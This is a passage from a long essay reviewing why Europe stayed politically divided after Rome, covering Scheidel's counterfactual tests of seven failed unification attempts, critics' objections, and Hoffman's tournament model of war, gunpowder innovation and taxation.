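If Qing China had mobilized soldiers at the Roman Republic's rate, it would have had an army of 8 million. Rome's rivals in the eastern Mediterranean had much lower rates. The Seleucid and Ptolemaic kingdoms, which ruled much of Alexander the Great's former empire, each relied on about 36,000 core troops and 15,000 mercenaries. Together they had fewer than two-thirds as many soldiers as Rome had in 225 BCE. They could not easily replace trained men, while Rome could usually raise another army after a defeat, and it lost many battles.

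By 100 CE the share of Rome's people in the army had fallen to 0.6 percent, so mass mobilisation explains how Rome conquered its empire better than how it kept it. Scheidel writes that large-scale mass mobilisation did not return to Europe until the French Revolution, yet Sweden in 1707 had a larger share of its people in the army than Rome did. That wasn't enough for Sweden, which had few people to draw on and whose military power collapsed later in the century. Rome kept its rate high for centuries because it could turn the people it defeated into soldiers for the next war.

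Rome also gained control of the sea early, after its first war with Carthage (264–241 BCE). No later power controlled the whole Mediterranean coast for long. Rome had struggled against a single naval opponent, and Scheidel thinks several might have stopped it. The climate also helped. Koyama cites the historian Kyle Harper's finding that warm, wet and predictable weather raised harvests around the Mediterranean during Rome's expansion. North-western Europe was thinly populated by comparison, and the gap narrowed only after farmers there cleared the forests and adopted the iron plough. A medieval ruler who gained the whole Mediterranean coast would therefore have controlled a smaller share of Europe's people than Rome did.

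Nobody could have recreated Rome's position at the edge of the state system, because Rome's own conquests had brought the west into it.

### The minimal rewrite test

For each later occasion, Scheidel considers how much history would have to change to produce a lasting empire. Koyama identifies two rules for this. The *minimal rewrite* rule allows only the smallest change that could make a difference, and no arbitrary interventions. The other rule excludes second-order effects, which are further changes that the original change might have set off. For example, a historian may suppose that an army won a battle it actually lost, but not that its general then founded a dynasty that later conquered Germany.

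Calling an outcome robust under these rules means only that many different histories would have ended in much the same way, not that every detail was inevitable.

Scheidel first applies the test to Rome's own rise. If Alexander had not died in 323 BCE, aged 32, he might have taken his army west and upset the balance of power in Italy before Rome dominated it. From the third century BCE onwards, however, Scheidel finds hardly any small change that would have stopped Rome. Many writers have imagined the Carthaginian general Hannibal marching on the city after his victory at Cannae in 216 BCE, a scenario Scheidel considers "unpromising". In the next two years, Hannibal failed three times to capture Nola, a much smaller city.

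### From Justinian to the Mongols

Justinian, who ruled the eastern Roman Empire from 527 to 565, had perhaps the best chance of restoring the western half. His armies took North Africa from the Vandals within about a year, but needed almost two decades to take Italy from the Ostrogoths. Meanwhile, bubonic plague killed a large part of the population and Persia attacked in the east. The Lombards invaded Italy in 568 and soon held much of it. According to Scheidel, even removing the plague, which would be a large change to history, would not have been enough to restore the western empire. The eastern empire lacked the manpower that had let earlier Romans conquer and hold western Europe, and Justinian's armies never tried to retake Gaul or Britain.

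Koyama points out that Scheidel leaves out an earlier attempt to recover North Africa, in 468, when the eastern emperor Leo I sent a fleet against the Vandals. They destroyed much of the fleet with fire ships. The west still had an emperor, and North Africa had been one of its richest sources of revenue. A Roman victory in that battle seems a smaller change to history than any Justinian would have needed to restore the empire. But it would have helped the old empire survive, while Scheidel is asking why nobody rebuilt it after it fell.

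The next chance came with the Arab expansion. Arab and Berber armies landed in Iberia in 711, conquered most of it within a few years, and raided deep into Gaul until the Franks under Charles Martel defeated them at Tours in 732. Scheidel accepts that a victory at Tours could have led to a lasting Arab presence north of the Pyrenees and some conversion to Islam. But the conquerors were divided among themselves, and the caliphs in distant Damascus had little control over the west. Within 25 years of the battle, the Berbers had revolted and Iberia had broken away under its own ruler. Keeping the caliphate united from Persia to the Atlantic would have required a much larger change to history than reversing one battle.

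In his review of the book, *But what if …* (Times Literary Supplement, 2020), the ancient historian Peter Thonemann objects that a European empire did not have to be ruled from Damascus. Victories in Gaul could have led to an independent Arab–Berber empire with its capital in Paris or Aachen. Scheidel's rules exclude this possibility because it is a second-order effect. Such a state would still have faced the problems that broke up the Frankish empire, but Thonemann is right that Scheidel tests only the least likely version of Arab success.

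The Franks themselves came closer. By 800, when the pope crowned him emperor, Charlemagne ruled most of western Europe outside Iberia and Britain. Frankish kings customarily divided the realm among their sons, and in 843 three of Charlemagne's grandsons split it between them. Scheidel treats this custom as a built-in limit on Frankish power. Thonemann suspects that someone could have found a way around it, for example if Charlemagne's son Louis had killed all but his eldest son.

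Chance had already left the whole realm to one ruler twice, despite the custom of dividing it among sons. Charlemagne ruled alone because his brother died young, and Louis inherited everything because his own brothers died before their father. A third undivided succession would have been a small change from what happened, but a lasting empire needed the same luck in every generation or an end to the custom. If each king had a one-in-three chance of leaving a single heir, the chance of five undivided successions in a row would be 1 in 243.

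From 962 to 1250, German kings held the title of emperor and tried to rule Germany and Italy together. The German princes elected them and kept their own armies, the cities of northern Italy defeated Frederick Barbarossa at Legnano in 1176, and several popes supported the emperors' enemies. According to Koyama, a would-be emperor in this period had to conquer territory and also create a tax system from nothing, break the local nobles, crush the independent cities and bring the Church under control. Winning at Legnano would have removed only one of these obstacles. Even an emperor who overcame them all would have held only Germany and Italy, and would still have had to conquer France, England and most of Iberia.

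The Mongols seem to have needed only a tiny change in events to conquer Europe. In April 1241 they destroyed a Polish and German army at Legnica and, two days later, the Hungarian army at Mohi, but they withdrew the following year. The Perfect Voice, a news site, attributes the withdrawal partly to the death of the Great Khan Ögedei in December 1241, which brought the Mongol princes home to choose a successor. It also cites the French historian René Grousset's opinion that nothing could have stopped them from reaching the Atlantic. If both claims are right, they might have conquered much of Europe if Ögedei had lived longer.

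Koyama agrees that the Mongols could beat European armies but doubts that they could have ruled large farming populations so far from the steppe. Even a complete victory would probably have left the unconquered west more divided. The Mongols later conquered southern China, so distance from the steppe alone doesn't prove they would have failed in Europe, but that conquest took decades and drew on the people and revenue of northern China. In Europe their nearest base would have been the much smaller Hungarian plain, and their empire was breaking up by about 1260.

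### The Habsburgs, the Ottomans and France

By 1519, the Habsburg ruler Charles V had inherited Spain, the Low Countries, southern Italy and Austria through marriages and early deaths in his family, and the German princes had elected him emperor. His territories surrounded France, which fought him repeatedly and allied with the Ottomans against him. Protestant princes in Germany also rebelled. When he abdicated in 1556, his son Philip II kept Spain, the Low Countries and the Italian lands, while his brother Ferdinand kept Austria and the imperial title.

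Charles actually had the kind of luck that a counterfactual might give him. At Pavia in 1525, his army destroyed the French force and captured the French king, Francis I. Francis signed a treaty that gave up large territories, was freed within about a year of his capture, and then rejected the treaty. France remained independent even though Charles had won about as complete a victory as anyone could plausibly imagine. To dominate Europe, he would have had to absorb France, hold off the Ottomans and contain the Reformation.

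Scheidel is less consistent about Philip II. According to Thonemann, he concedes that Philip could have conquered England in 1588, but then suggests that harsh Spanish rule there might have strengthened Dutch and German resistance. Scheidel's rules exclude second-order effects like this. If he allows for resistance spreading after a Spanish victory, he should also allow for an Arab–Berber kingdom forming after a victory at Tours.

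The Ottomans obstructed the Habsburgs, but they might also have unified Europe themselves. In 1529 Sultan Süleyman's army left Constantinople in May, reached Vienna in late September and gave up the siege less than three weeks later. If it had arrived earlier, it might have taken the city. The Ottomans would have needed bases much farther west to rule Germany and France, and probably a lasting peace with Persia to the east.

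France made the last attempts. Louis XIV fought coalitions for much of his reign. In 1695 he had about 2 percent of the population in the army, a high rate for the time, but England had reached 2 percent too. His enemies could match his rate of mobilisation, which Rome's enemies had been unable to do, and they could also combine their armies. Political scientists call it *balancing* when weaker polities join forces against the strongest. Koyama notes that by this period every attempt to dominate Europe met with balancing.

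A small accident could have weakened the coalition against Louis. William of Orange, the Dutch leader, took the English throne in 1689 and brought England into the war against France. Thonemann imagines him dying in a fall from his horse two years earlier, and argues that nobody, including Scheidel, knows what would have followed.

Napoleon had one of Rome's advantages, mass conscription, which the French Revolution had brought back. By 1810 he dominated most of the continent. But Britain controlled the sea, he lost most of his army invading Russia in 1812, and a coalition defeated him in 1813 and 1814. Scheidel argues that a more cautious Napoleon would have ruled a smaller share of Europe's people than Rome had, and that a more ambitious one was bound to overreach. Thonemann replies that this amounts to saying no Napoleon could have got the balance right. The objection is fair if the argument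 rests on Napoleon's character. It has less force against another explanation, that France's enemies could also raise mass armies. Prussia, for example, introduced general conscription within a year of Napoleon's defeat in Russia.

### Disputes about the test

Thonemann's broader criticism is that the rules produce the conclusion. If a historian may change only small things and consider only their immediate effects, the imagined history will stay close to the real one. The Frankish and Mongol cases illustrate this best. In both, a small change could have made the empire much larger for a time or helped it last longer, and the disagreement is about what would have happened a generation later.

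The test doesn't always favour the actual outcome, since Scheidel finds that Alexander could have prevented Rome's empire. But that scenario depends on a long chain of effects, from a Macedonian campaign in Italy to Rome not conquering Gaul almost three centuries later. Scheidel seems to allow more second-order effects here than he does for Tours.

The comparison is also uneven because preventing an empire is easier than creating one. Building an empire takes a long series of conquests that must all succeed, so small changes will stop empires more often than they create them, whatever the underlying odds. This strengthens Koyama's complaint that Scheidel applies the strictest counterfactual analysis to Europe, and that nobody has done the same for a China that stayed divided. An equally strict test for China would look for small changes that could have prevented reunification, which should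 be easier to find than changes that could have created an empire in Europe.

The Sui dynasty provides some candidates. Its founder, Yang Jian, took the throne in 581 from a child emperor of the Northern Zhou, the dynasty that had reunited the north four years earlier. He could do this because two adult emperors had died, one in his thirties in 578 and the other at about 20 in 580. If either had lived, there might have been no Sui dynasty. A Northern Zhou emperor might well have conquered the south instead, but the ban on second-order effects excludes that possibility. The ban therefore makes China's reunification look fragile for the same reason it makes Europe's division look solid.

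Koyama nevertheless defends Scheidel's conclusion. He accepts that unlikely things happen and that an Arab victory might have changed a great deal, but says the argument depends on the chance of a lasting, centralised empire being low after Rome fell and declining over time. This claim is more reasonable than Scheidel's statement that no plausible minimal rewrite of history was likely to produce such an empire. But it is a claim about probability, so defending it requires some way to count the histories in which an empire forms.

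With the explicit models that Turchin prefers, a modeller can change one event, let its consequences follow, and repeat the exercise many times. Koyama gives an example of why stating the assumptions helps. In 1964 the economic historian Robert Fogel calculated that American economic growth would have been almost as high without railways. He assumed that businesses always used each input up to the point where its extra output just covered its cost. Hornbeck and Rotemberg later dropped this assumption and found that railways mattered much more. Fogel's answer was misleading, but because he had stated his assumptions, others could see which one to change.

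The fractured-land runs that began with Charlemagne's empire come closest to what Turchin wants, because they allowed for centuries of knock-on effects. However, the simulation has no inheritance customs, nobles or popes, so it can't test Scheidel's reasons why the Frankish and German empires failed. In *Exploring Alternative Ancient Histories*, a guest post on Turchin's website, Bennett also addresses Scheidel's question and argues that computers have become indispensable for studying such long processes.

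Scheidel defends the method mainly by arguing that historians can't avoid counterfactuals. Anyone who says that an event changed the course of history is making a claim about what would have happened without it, and readers can criticise such claims more easily when they are explicit. *Unmaking the West* (Tetlock, Lebow and Parker, 2006), an earlier collection of what-if scenarios on world history, opens with a chapter on why scholars can't do without them. Thonemann also accepts that historians need counterfactuals, and disputes only the rules for using them.

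Scheidel also answered a hostile review by Richard Hodges in the *Journal of Roman Archaeology* with two replies in 2021, the short *In defense of big history* and the longer *Farewell to Standards?*, which covers method, substance and professional responsibility. He has since moved towards much larger counterfactuals. Stanford University's *Presentations*, a list of his lectures, includes a "maximal counterfactual" about a world without Europe, presented in Manchester in 2023 and in Vienna in December 2025.

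### How much seven failures prove

Seven failures in a row sound like strong evidence that Europe could not be united, but the number alone proves little. Suppose each attempt had the same chance of success, p, and the attempts were independent. The chance that all seven would fail is

(1 − p)⁷

If each attempt had a 10 percent chance of success, all seven would fail 48 percent of the time. At 35 percent, all seven would still fail about 5 percent of the time. Seven failures are therefore compatible with fairly good odds at each attempt, and Scheidel's conclusion depends on the detailed analysis of each case.

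The attempts were not independent either. The division of the Frankish empire in 843 created the kingdoms that became France and Germany, and France later did more than any other Christian state to stop Charles V. The Ottomans diverted Charles's armies from France and Germany, while his family's lands blocked the Ottoman advance up the Danube. Koyama describes Europe's fragmentation as self-reinforcing, because each century of division left states better established and harder to absorb. If so, the later failures partly resulted from the earlier ones, and most of the evidence comes from the early attempts by Justinian, the Arabs and the Franks. Historians also know least about what was possible in those centuries.

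Two explanations are consistent with the seven failures. Geography might have kept the odds of success low throughout, or a few early failures might have locked in a division that could have gone the other way, in which case an early success might have locked in unity. The variety of obstacles gives some support to the geographical explanation, because removing the plague or one hostile coalition would have left many others. But any historian who studies a failed empire in enough detail will find several reasons why it failed.

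Other parts of the world provide more independent evidence. Turchin, who rejects Scheidel's verbal counterfactuals, thinks the book is strongest when it compares Europe with the rest of Eurasia. Scheidel ranks East Asia as the region most favourable to recurring empires and Europe as the least, with South Asia and the Middle East in between. He attributes much of the difference to the steppe. Koyama finds Scheidel's treatment of India and the Middle East more cursory than that of Europe and China, partly because historians have studied state formation there less.

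Even these regions influenced one another. Jacobin's *The Roman Road to Capitalism and the Rise of the West* (2021) raises the problem that such influences make it hard to identify the crucial factor in theories of modernity. The same problem applies to empires, since the Mongols who invaded Hungary in 1241 belonged to the same empire that reunified China in 1279.

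## Hoffman's tournament of rival rulers

By the sixteenth century, Europe's great powers were fighting one another almost constantly, but none eliminated the rest. Hoffman models this rivalry as a *tournament*, in which rulers repeatedly fight winner-take-all wars and spend heavily to win a prize. The model explains why Europeans improved gunpowder weapons more than anyone else. It doesn't explain why Europe was divided, because it assumes there are already rivals of similar strength. Hoffman writes that it "certainly cannot account for the lack of a hegemon in Europe".

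The model still helps explain division because it shows when rivals keep fighting and when the weaker one gives up. Hoffman also investigated why the winners of Europe's wars did not absorb the losers.

### When rulers go to war

Hoffman gives two main reasons why European rulers fought instead of settling their disputes by agreement. The first is that rulers made the decisions, but their subjects bore most of the burden of war. Kings also seldom lost much when they were defeated. From 1498 to 1789, no sovereign of a major western European power lost the throne after losing a foreign war.

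Second, the prize was often hard to divide. A king could not win glory without fighting, and some territory was too important to trade. In 1715, Peter the Great refused to return Riga and Livonia to Sweden because Swedish control there would have threatened St Petersburg, and nothing Sweden could offer would have made up for that.

In the model, two rulers consider fighting for a prize worth P. Each must pay a fixed cost, b, to set up an army and a tax system. Each then chooses how many resources, z, to raise for the war, at a political cost of c per unit. This political cost is high where taxpayers rebel or nobles resist, and low where people pay and enlist willingly. Ruler 1 has the lower political cost.

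Ruler 1's chance of winning is z₁/(z₁ + z₂). This is the contest function that the fractured-land simulation uses on flat land, except that here the rulers choose how much to spend. Ruler 1's expected gain is

P × z₁/(z₁ + z₂) − c₁z₁ − b

Each ruler keeps raising resources until one more unit would cost as much as it adds to the expected prize. For the two rulers, this happens when

Pz₂/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₁ and Pz₁/(z₁ + z₂)² = c₂

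Adding the two equations gives their total spending:

z₁ + z₂ = P/(c₁ + c₂)

Dividing one equation by the other shows that the ruler with the lower political cost raises proportionally more, so ruler 1 wins with probability c₂/(c₁ + c₂). Ruler 2's expected gain is then P × [c₁/(c₁ + c₂)]² − b. Ruler 2 will fight only if this is at least zero, which means that

P ≥ b(1 + c₂/c₁)²

Ruler 1 has better odds, so if ruler 2 is willing to fight, ruler 1 is too. The table shows three cases with a prize of 100 and a fixed cost of 5.

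| Political costs | Smallest prize worth a war | Outcome | Total spending on the war |
|---|---|---|---|
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 1.2 | 24.2 | War, ruler 1 wins with chance 0.55 | 45 |
| c₁ = 1, c₂ = 4 | 125 | Peace, ruler 1 takes the prize | 0 |
| c₁ = 10, c₂ = 12 | 24.2 | War, ruler 1 wins with chance 0.55 | 4.5 |

In the first case the rulers are well matched, so both fight. Together they spend about 60, including the fixed costs, fighting over a prize worth 100.

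In the second case, ruler 2 would have a one in five chance of winning, and fighting would leave ruler 2 slightly worse off on average. Ruler 2 therefore stays out, and ruler 1 gets the prize by paying only the fixed cost. This counts as peace in the model, though it is peace under a stronger ruler. With this prize and fixed cost, war stops once ruler 2's political cost is about 3.5 times ruler 1's.

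In the third case, the rulers are as well matched as in the first, but both find it ten times as hard to raise resources. They still fight, but spend only a tenth as much.

Distance makes peace more likely because a ruler who needs a large fleet or invasion force faces a higher fixed cost of going to war. If that cost, b, were 20 instead of 5, ruler 2 would stay out whenever raising resources cost him more than about 1.24 times what it cost ruler 1. Europe's major powers were close together, and many rulers had inherited tax offices and dockyards their predecessors had paid for.

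The model leaves out alliances, and each pair of rulers makes a single decision for their whole reigns. Hoffman defends this by noting that foreign policy often changed completely with a new ruler. More important for the question of division, the next pair of rulers comes from the same two countries, so a ruler who loses gets no prize, but the country always survives to fight again.

### How war improved weapons

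Before the nineteenth century, armies mostly improved their weapons through what economists call learning by doing. They saw what worked in one war and copied or refined it for the next. For example, after losing the Seven Years War in 1763, the French redesigned their field guns to make them lighter and easier to move.

Hoffman models military innovation as a lottery. Each unit of military spending gives a ruler one random draw from a range of possible innovations, and the best draw becomes the new state of the art. Spending by either side adds draws and so makes a better innovation more likely. What people know at the time sets the upper limit of the range.

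If innovations were spread evenly between zero and that limit, the best draw would on average fall 2 percent short of the limit in the first case in the table and 18 percent short in the third, although war is equally likely in both. An innovation of size x makes each unit of spending in the next war count as 1 + x units.

Old technologies improve slowly in the model because people have already found most of the possible improvements. Mounted archery dated back to about 800 BCE, and war galleys were also ancient. Gunpowder weapons were new and had much more room to improve.

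Continued progress in gunpowder weapons required frequent war, heavy spending, a focus on these weapons over older ones, and few obstacles to copying rivals. Western Europe met the last condition partly because rulers could not keep military skills at home. Charles V banned the gunsmiths of Nuremberg from selling firearms to the French king, but the ban failed.

### The evidence from Europe

On average, Europe's principal powers were at war 71 percent of the time between 1550 and 1600, 54 percent in 1650–1700, and 29 percent in 1750–1800. Military spending stayed high even as wars became less frequent. In the 1780s, it was more than 7 percent of national income in France and 12 percent in Britain, compared with about 5 percent in the United States at the end of the Cold War.

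Major European governments spent 40 to 80 percent of their budgets directly on their armed forces. With subsidies to allies and debts from earlier wars included, the share could exceed 90 percent in England, France and Prussia. By contrast, building the palace of Versailles took less than 2 percent of Louis XIV's tax revenue.

Hoffman tested whether all this spending improved weapons by comparing their prices with the cost of labour, metal and other inputs. If a gun gets cheaper while its inputs don't, gunsmiths have become more productive. Across five series of English and French prices for artillery, muskets and pistols, median productivity growth was 0.6 percent a year. Productivity in the major sectors of preindustrial economies typically grew by 0.1 percent a year or less. Over three centuries, growth of 0.6 percent a year would multiply output sixfold, while 0.1 percent would raise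 it by about a third.

The price of English pistols relative to spades fell by a factor of about six between the mid-sixteenth and early eighteenth centuries. Prices don't capture improvements in how soldiers used their weapons. In 1600, many French infantrymen carried pikes, and the muskets often misfired. By 1750, all of them had flintlock muskets with bayonets, and the average rate of successful fire per man had risen tenfold, from one shot every five minutes to two every minute.

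These figures show that weapons improved, but not that the tournament caused the improvement. The estimates also vary, and the one for French muskets is too small to distinguish from zero. The case for the model depends more on comparisons with other places that had guns and fought many wars.

### Rivals elsewhere in Eurasia

In *Why Was It Europeans Who Conquered the World?*, a working-paper version of the argument, Hoffman says that competition, which historians often credit for Europe's military lead, can't explain it alone. His main evidence is India. After the Mughal Empire broke up in the eighteenth century, its successor states fought constantly, used gunpowder, and hired soldiers and gunsmiths in a busy market. Yet apart from the rocket, most of their new weapons and tactics came from Europe.

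Hoffman explains this as a war between rulers who both had high political costs, like the third case in the table. Local elites kept much of the revenue. Even Mysore, which had perhaps the best tax system in South Asia, had no regular tax revenue in 1725. Succession fights also reduced the value of the prize, since a victorious prince might soon lose his throne to a relative.

Nobody can observe political costs directly, which weakens this explanation. Hoffman often infers them from low wartime taxes, then uses them to explain why rulers spent so little. This argument is circular unless other evidence shows that raising money was hard. There is some from Mysore, where the ruler Tipu Sultan tried and failed to replace the local tax collectors, but there are no good figures for Indian tax revenue as a whole.

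Japan is a clearer test because it went from many rivals to one ruler within a few decades. In the sixteenth century, its warlords fought constantly, raised huge armies relative to the population, and quickly adopted firearms. They may have discovered volley fire, in which rows of musketeers take turns shooting and reloading, before Europeans did. By the early seventeenth century, three successive warlords had unified the country. Once the Tokugawa shoguns ended the internal wars, innovation stopped, although the shoguns kept their guns and Japanese elites still admired martial skill.

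China fought foreign enemies in 56 percent of the years from 1500 to 1799, slightly more often than France or England, but it fought foreign enemies other than nomads in only 3 percent of the years in that period. Guns were of limited use against riders on the open steppe, so the emperors also had to pay for mounted archers. The Chinese did use guns against rebels and pirates, whom the war figures leave out. China also taxed lightly, collecting about 8 grams of silver per person in 1776, compared with 61 in France and 180 in England.

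China's size also discouraged rivals from fighting it, though not always. The Japanese ruler Toyotomi Hideyoshi invaded Korea, China's ally, in 1592 and 1597. He failed, and complained that his country was too small to supply the troops he needed to conquer China.

The historian Tonio Andrade gives China more credit as an innovator in *The Gunpowder Age* (2016). Hoffman, who read the book in manuscript, cites it for evidence that Chinese soldiers used volley fire in the late fourteenth century, long before Europeans. By 1700, European warships were probably better than Chinese ones, but European infantry drill was not. Chinese officials eagerly copied Portuguese cannon but had less reason to copy European forts, because their own thick city walls could withstand bombardment.

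Andrade's evidence implies that Europe's lead came later and was smaller than a simple story of Chinese stagnation suggests. This is less of a problem for the tournament model, because the Chinese made the most progress with guns when they were fighting opponents who also had them, for example around the founding of the Ming dynasty in 1368 and again from the late sixteenth century.

Andrade's work also shows that copied techniques could easily be lost. In 1662, the Ming loyalist Koxinga drove the Dutch from their main fort in Taiwan after a German defector showed his army how to build European siege works. Four years later, his heirs failed to take a new Dutch fort because they apparently no longer knew how to build them.

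Musket prices are some evidence that Europe was ahead of China. Relative to food, a Chinese matchlock musket cost about three and a half times as much as an English musket in 1619, and a different kind of Chinese musket cost over five times as much in 1630. But two prices are not much evidence about a whole empire, and Hoffman acknowledges that Europe's guns might have been cheaper because capital was cheaper there.

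The Ottomans had more chances to learn from European armies because they fought them directly. But they also spent more on older forms of warfare. At the end of the seventeenth century, cavalry made up 40 to 50 percent of their army, compared with 30 percent in France, and they still needed galleys. In the eighteenth century, their central government raised less revenue than the median major European power. They lost 30 percent of their 23 wars between 1500 and 1699, and 56 percent of their nine wars in the next century. The change is in the direction the model predicts, but nine wars are too few to establish it firmly.

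### Why winners left large losers standing

European rulers spent heavily on war, but surprisingly, the winners did not take over the losers' kingdoms. One possible reason is that Western European rulers had often been related since Carolingian times, so a victor might have hesitated to kill or dethrone a defeated king. Churchmen also urged rulers to show mercy.

If this mattered, defeated rulers in western Europe should have kept their thrones more often than those elsewhere. Hoffman tested this prediction with 595 war outcomes from 1500 to 1789, each recording how one country fared in one war. Losing raised a ruler's chance of being dethroned by 29 percentage points. Rulers of big powers were safer than average, by 7.0 points in western Europe and 5.8 points in the rest of Eurasia.

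The difference between those two figures has a p-value of 0.49, so if European victors were no more merciful than others, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about half the time. Hoffman reads it as a 49 percent chance that there was no difference, but a p-value doesn't measure that. A small European advantage is still possible. If the errors in the two estimates were independent, the result would be compatible with a true difference of up to about 5 points.

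The test therefore provides no evidence that European rulers were especially merciful. However, it starts in 1500, when Europe had already been divided for a thousand years. It also measures whether rulers kept their thrones rather than whether their countries survived, and a victor could replace a king without annexing the kingdom.

Hoffman himself argues that occupying a large country cost too much. Before railways and telegraphs, a conqueror could not station troops in every town or send a mobile force to stop every revolt and tax strike. It made more sense to take a border province, extract concessions and leave the defeated ruler in charge. But Hoffman allows that a conqueror could succeed either with overwhelming force that attracted local allies, as Cortés did in Mexico, or by taking over an existing administration, as the Manchus did in China.

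This explains well why France did not annex all of Spain after a victory, but less well why smaller gains did not accumulate. A king who took one province in each war could in principle build an empire over several generations without having to occupy a large country all at once.

It also can't explain the contrast with China by itself, because Chinese conquerors had no railways or telegraphs either. Hoffman makes the same objection to Dudley (1991), who explained the size of states by military and communications technologies that both regions had. The exception for the Manchus is more useful. Holding a large country became much cheaper if a conqueror could keep the officials who already collected the taxes.

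### Whether rivalry preserves division

The gunpowder tournament cannot have been the original cause of Europe's division, because the first guns appeared in Europe around 1326, about 850 years after the last western Roman emperor lost power. At most, the tournament helped keep Europe divided.

Eloranta (2016), in a review of Hoffman's book for the economic history site EH.Net, calls the absence of a hegemon crucial to the model. Scheidel (2017), writing in *The Montréal Review*, also considers division vital, and argues that competitive innovation might have stalled if anything like the Roman Empire had returned. Hoffman agrees that rivalry first required division, which he traces to earlier political history and western Christianity.

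Scheidel finds the model powerful but thinks Hoffman dismisses geography too readily, especially western Europe's shelter from the steppe. Hoffman argues that states acquire a nomad frontier by growing, but this doesn't fully resolve the objection, because smaller states beside the steppe, such as Poland, also needed cavalry.

Eloranta objects that Hoffman pays too little attention to how rulers financed their wars, especially the advantage of cheap loans. Hoffman's model includes borrowing, but only as one more way to raise resources. Credit could matter more than that for the survival of small states. The Netherlands and Britain had fewer people than France, but they could tax and borrow heavily for their size. This kept them in contests that, according to the model, they would otherwise have avoided.

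Easy copying could also help preserve division. If rivals soon copy a ruler's new weapons, one victory doesn't give a permanent advantage. But easy copying wasn't enough in Japan, which met all the model's conditions for innovation in the sixteenth century and still ended up with one ruler. In the model, the rivalry lasts because each loser's country survives. If winners keep what they conquer, as in the fractured-land simulation, one may outgrow the rest.

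The rivals' size may explain part of the difference. Japan's unifiers defeated warlords whose domains were small enough to absorb or control, while France and Spain were already large kingdoms when their long wars began around 1500. If the cost of occupying a state rose steeply with its size, rivalry could preserve a division among large states but not among small ones.

India shows that even large states were not always safe. The British East India Company, a trading firm with its own army, conquered much of the subcontinent in the eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries. It could raise money more cheaply than its Indian rivals, and it used some of that money to hire away their best officers. It also made deals with local elites, who accepted its taxes in return for protection. The cost of occupying a country therefore depended on its size, its roads, and whether the people who already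 ran it would work for the conqueror.

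## Taxes, the Church and culture

After Rome fell, its tax system gradually disappeared in western Europe, which left later conquerors without one to take over. Chinese dynasties, however, could restore the land tax after each collapse. Koyama treats this as the first part of a divergence between European and Chinese institutions from 500 to 1000. Historians and economists also cite the Catholic Church, a warrior culture and the Chinese civil service as explanations.

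Any of these might have kept Europe divided or helped reunite China, but most of them took shape after Europe had split up. An institution that appeared around 1000 can't explain why nobody had restored the western empire by then, but it could have made the division harder to undo.

### How western kings lost their taxes

Rome paid its soldiers out of taxes, but the kings who replaced it mostly paid theirs with land. Mokyr and Tabellini (2023) explain in *Social Organizations and Political Institutions* that the lords who received this land raised the troops themselves and took over taxes, justice and security on it. They could also grant parts of the land to their own followers. A king could give orders to his lords but not to the lords' men, so he controlled most of his kingdom only indirectly.

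This made conquest less useful, because a king who paid his followers with land gave away much of what he won and did not become much stronger. An emperor with a working tax system could tax a new province and spend the money on the next war. The fractured-land simulation leaves out this difference, because it adds the full productivity of every conquered cell to the state's strength.

Armies shrank as well. Rome had used about 40,000 troops to subdue Gaul and Britain, but Visigothic Spain and Anglo-Saxon England could not field more than 5,000. In the ninth century, kingdoms could change hands in battles between barely more than 10,000 men. Each soldier also cost more as armoured horsemen became more important. Hoffman reports that a knight needed about 50 pounds of iron, which could take a forge 10 to 15 days to produce.

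Rulers with small armies could still conquer their rivals, whose armies were small too. Charlemagne conquered most of western Europe without a permanent tax system. But a few thousand men could not garrison half a continent, and lords with their own land and troops could ignore a distant king. The loss of taxes therefore better explains why European conquests didn't last than why so few rulers made them.

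In China, tax revenue dropped sharply after the Han dynasty, but rulers never stopped taxing farmland. Even in the fourth and fifth centuries, when the country was divided, they kept enough officials to collect taxes, demand labour and maintain a central cavalry, so they could force local elites to cooperate. By about 1000, the Song dynasty had an army of perhaps more than a million and four or five times the revenue of Rome at its peak. The Song figures are less informative than the evidence from the divided centuries, because a large united country would have had a large army and revenue anyway.

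China had the advantage of a tax system that covered the whole country and that a new dynasty could take over. High taxes did not hold the country together, since its people paid much less in the eighteenth century than the French or English did.

Mokyr and Tabellini attribute the difference to the way the western empire fell. Centuries of invasion, plague and shrinking trade left little to tax, and the Germanic newcomers had a tradition of independent war leaders. On this account, Rome's collapse partly caused the loss of taxes. Koyama also reports that the need to fight steppe nomads kept central military authority in China from disintegrating completely during crises. If so, taxation was a proximate cause and the steppe was the ultimate one. The eastern Roman Empire kept its tax system but still failed to recover the whole of the west, so a tax system wasn't enough by itself.

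### How taxes came back

European rulers eventually found ways to tax again, through what Hoffman calls *political learning*. A ruler learns, usually during or soon after a war, how to raise more money with less resistance. In the tournament model, this makes each unit of resources politically easier to raise. Hoffman assumes that spending on war gives a ruler a chance of finding an easier method, which then benefits the ruler's successors.

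France learned in this way during the Hundred Years War. At first its kings could collect taxes only while fighting, so even a truce ended the payments. In 1356 the English captured King John II, and his subjects had to pay taxes in peacetime to ransom him. His son Charles V made the taxes permanent in the 1360s by adjusting them to suit the nobles and using the money to suppress bands of unemployed soldiers. In Montpellier, where records survive, the annual amount collected per household may have risen 21-fold between 1320–1333 and 1368–1370.

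Other rulers made different bargains. The elector of Brandenburg gave his nobles more power over their serfs in return for a temporary tax, then used the army that the tax funded to help make higher taxes permanent. In England, Parliament gained control of spending after the revolution of 1688–1689. Lenders came to trust the government much more, and its long-term debt grew from nothing in 1693 to about 45 percent of national output in 1715.

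Rulers could copy a rival's cannon more easily than its political institutions. The kings of France may have wanted a navy like Britain's, but they didn't want a parliament with as much control over public money as Britain's had. Hoffman therefore expects the gaps in strength between rulers to widen until the weaker ones stop competing.

This could produce a hegemon as easily as a balance of power. Hoffman uses the same idea to explain how Qin and the unifiers of Japan outgrew their rivals. In Europe, several large kingdoms learned to tax within a few centuries of one another. Mokyr and Tabellini likewise argue that no European state had a head start when rulers began to rebuild their governments.

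The bargains may also have made later conquests less profitable. Many limited who paid taxes or how much a particular province owed, and a conqueror who wanted local elites to cooperate would often have had to respect those limits. So the absence of taxes in the early Middle Ages could have helped keep Europe divided even after taxes returned.

### Popes against emperors

The Church was one of the powers that grew while kings were weak. Grzymala-Busse (2023) argues in *Tilly Goes to Church* that medieval popes deliberately divided the rulers who threatened them. The title refers to the sociologist Charles Tilly, who traced Europe's states to wars between secular rulers.

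German emperors once controlled the papacy. Henry III in effect appointed four popes before he died in 1056. In 1059, reformers gave the cardinals the power to choose the pope, and from 1075 popes and emperors fought over who should appoint bishops. Bishops collected taxes, judged disputes and defended territory, and emperors relied on them as a counterweight to the nobles. An emperor who lost control of the bishops would lose much of his administration.

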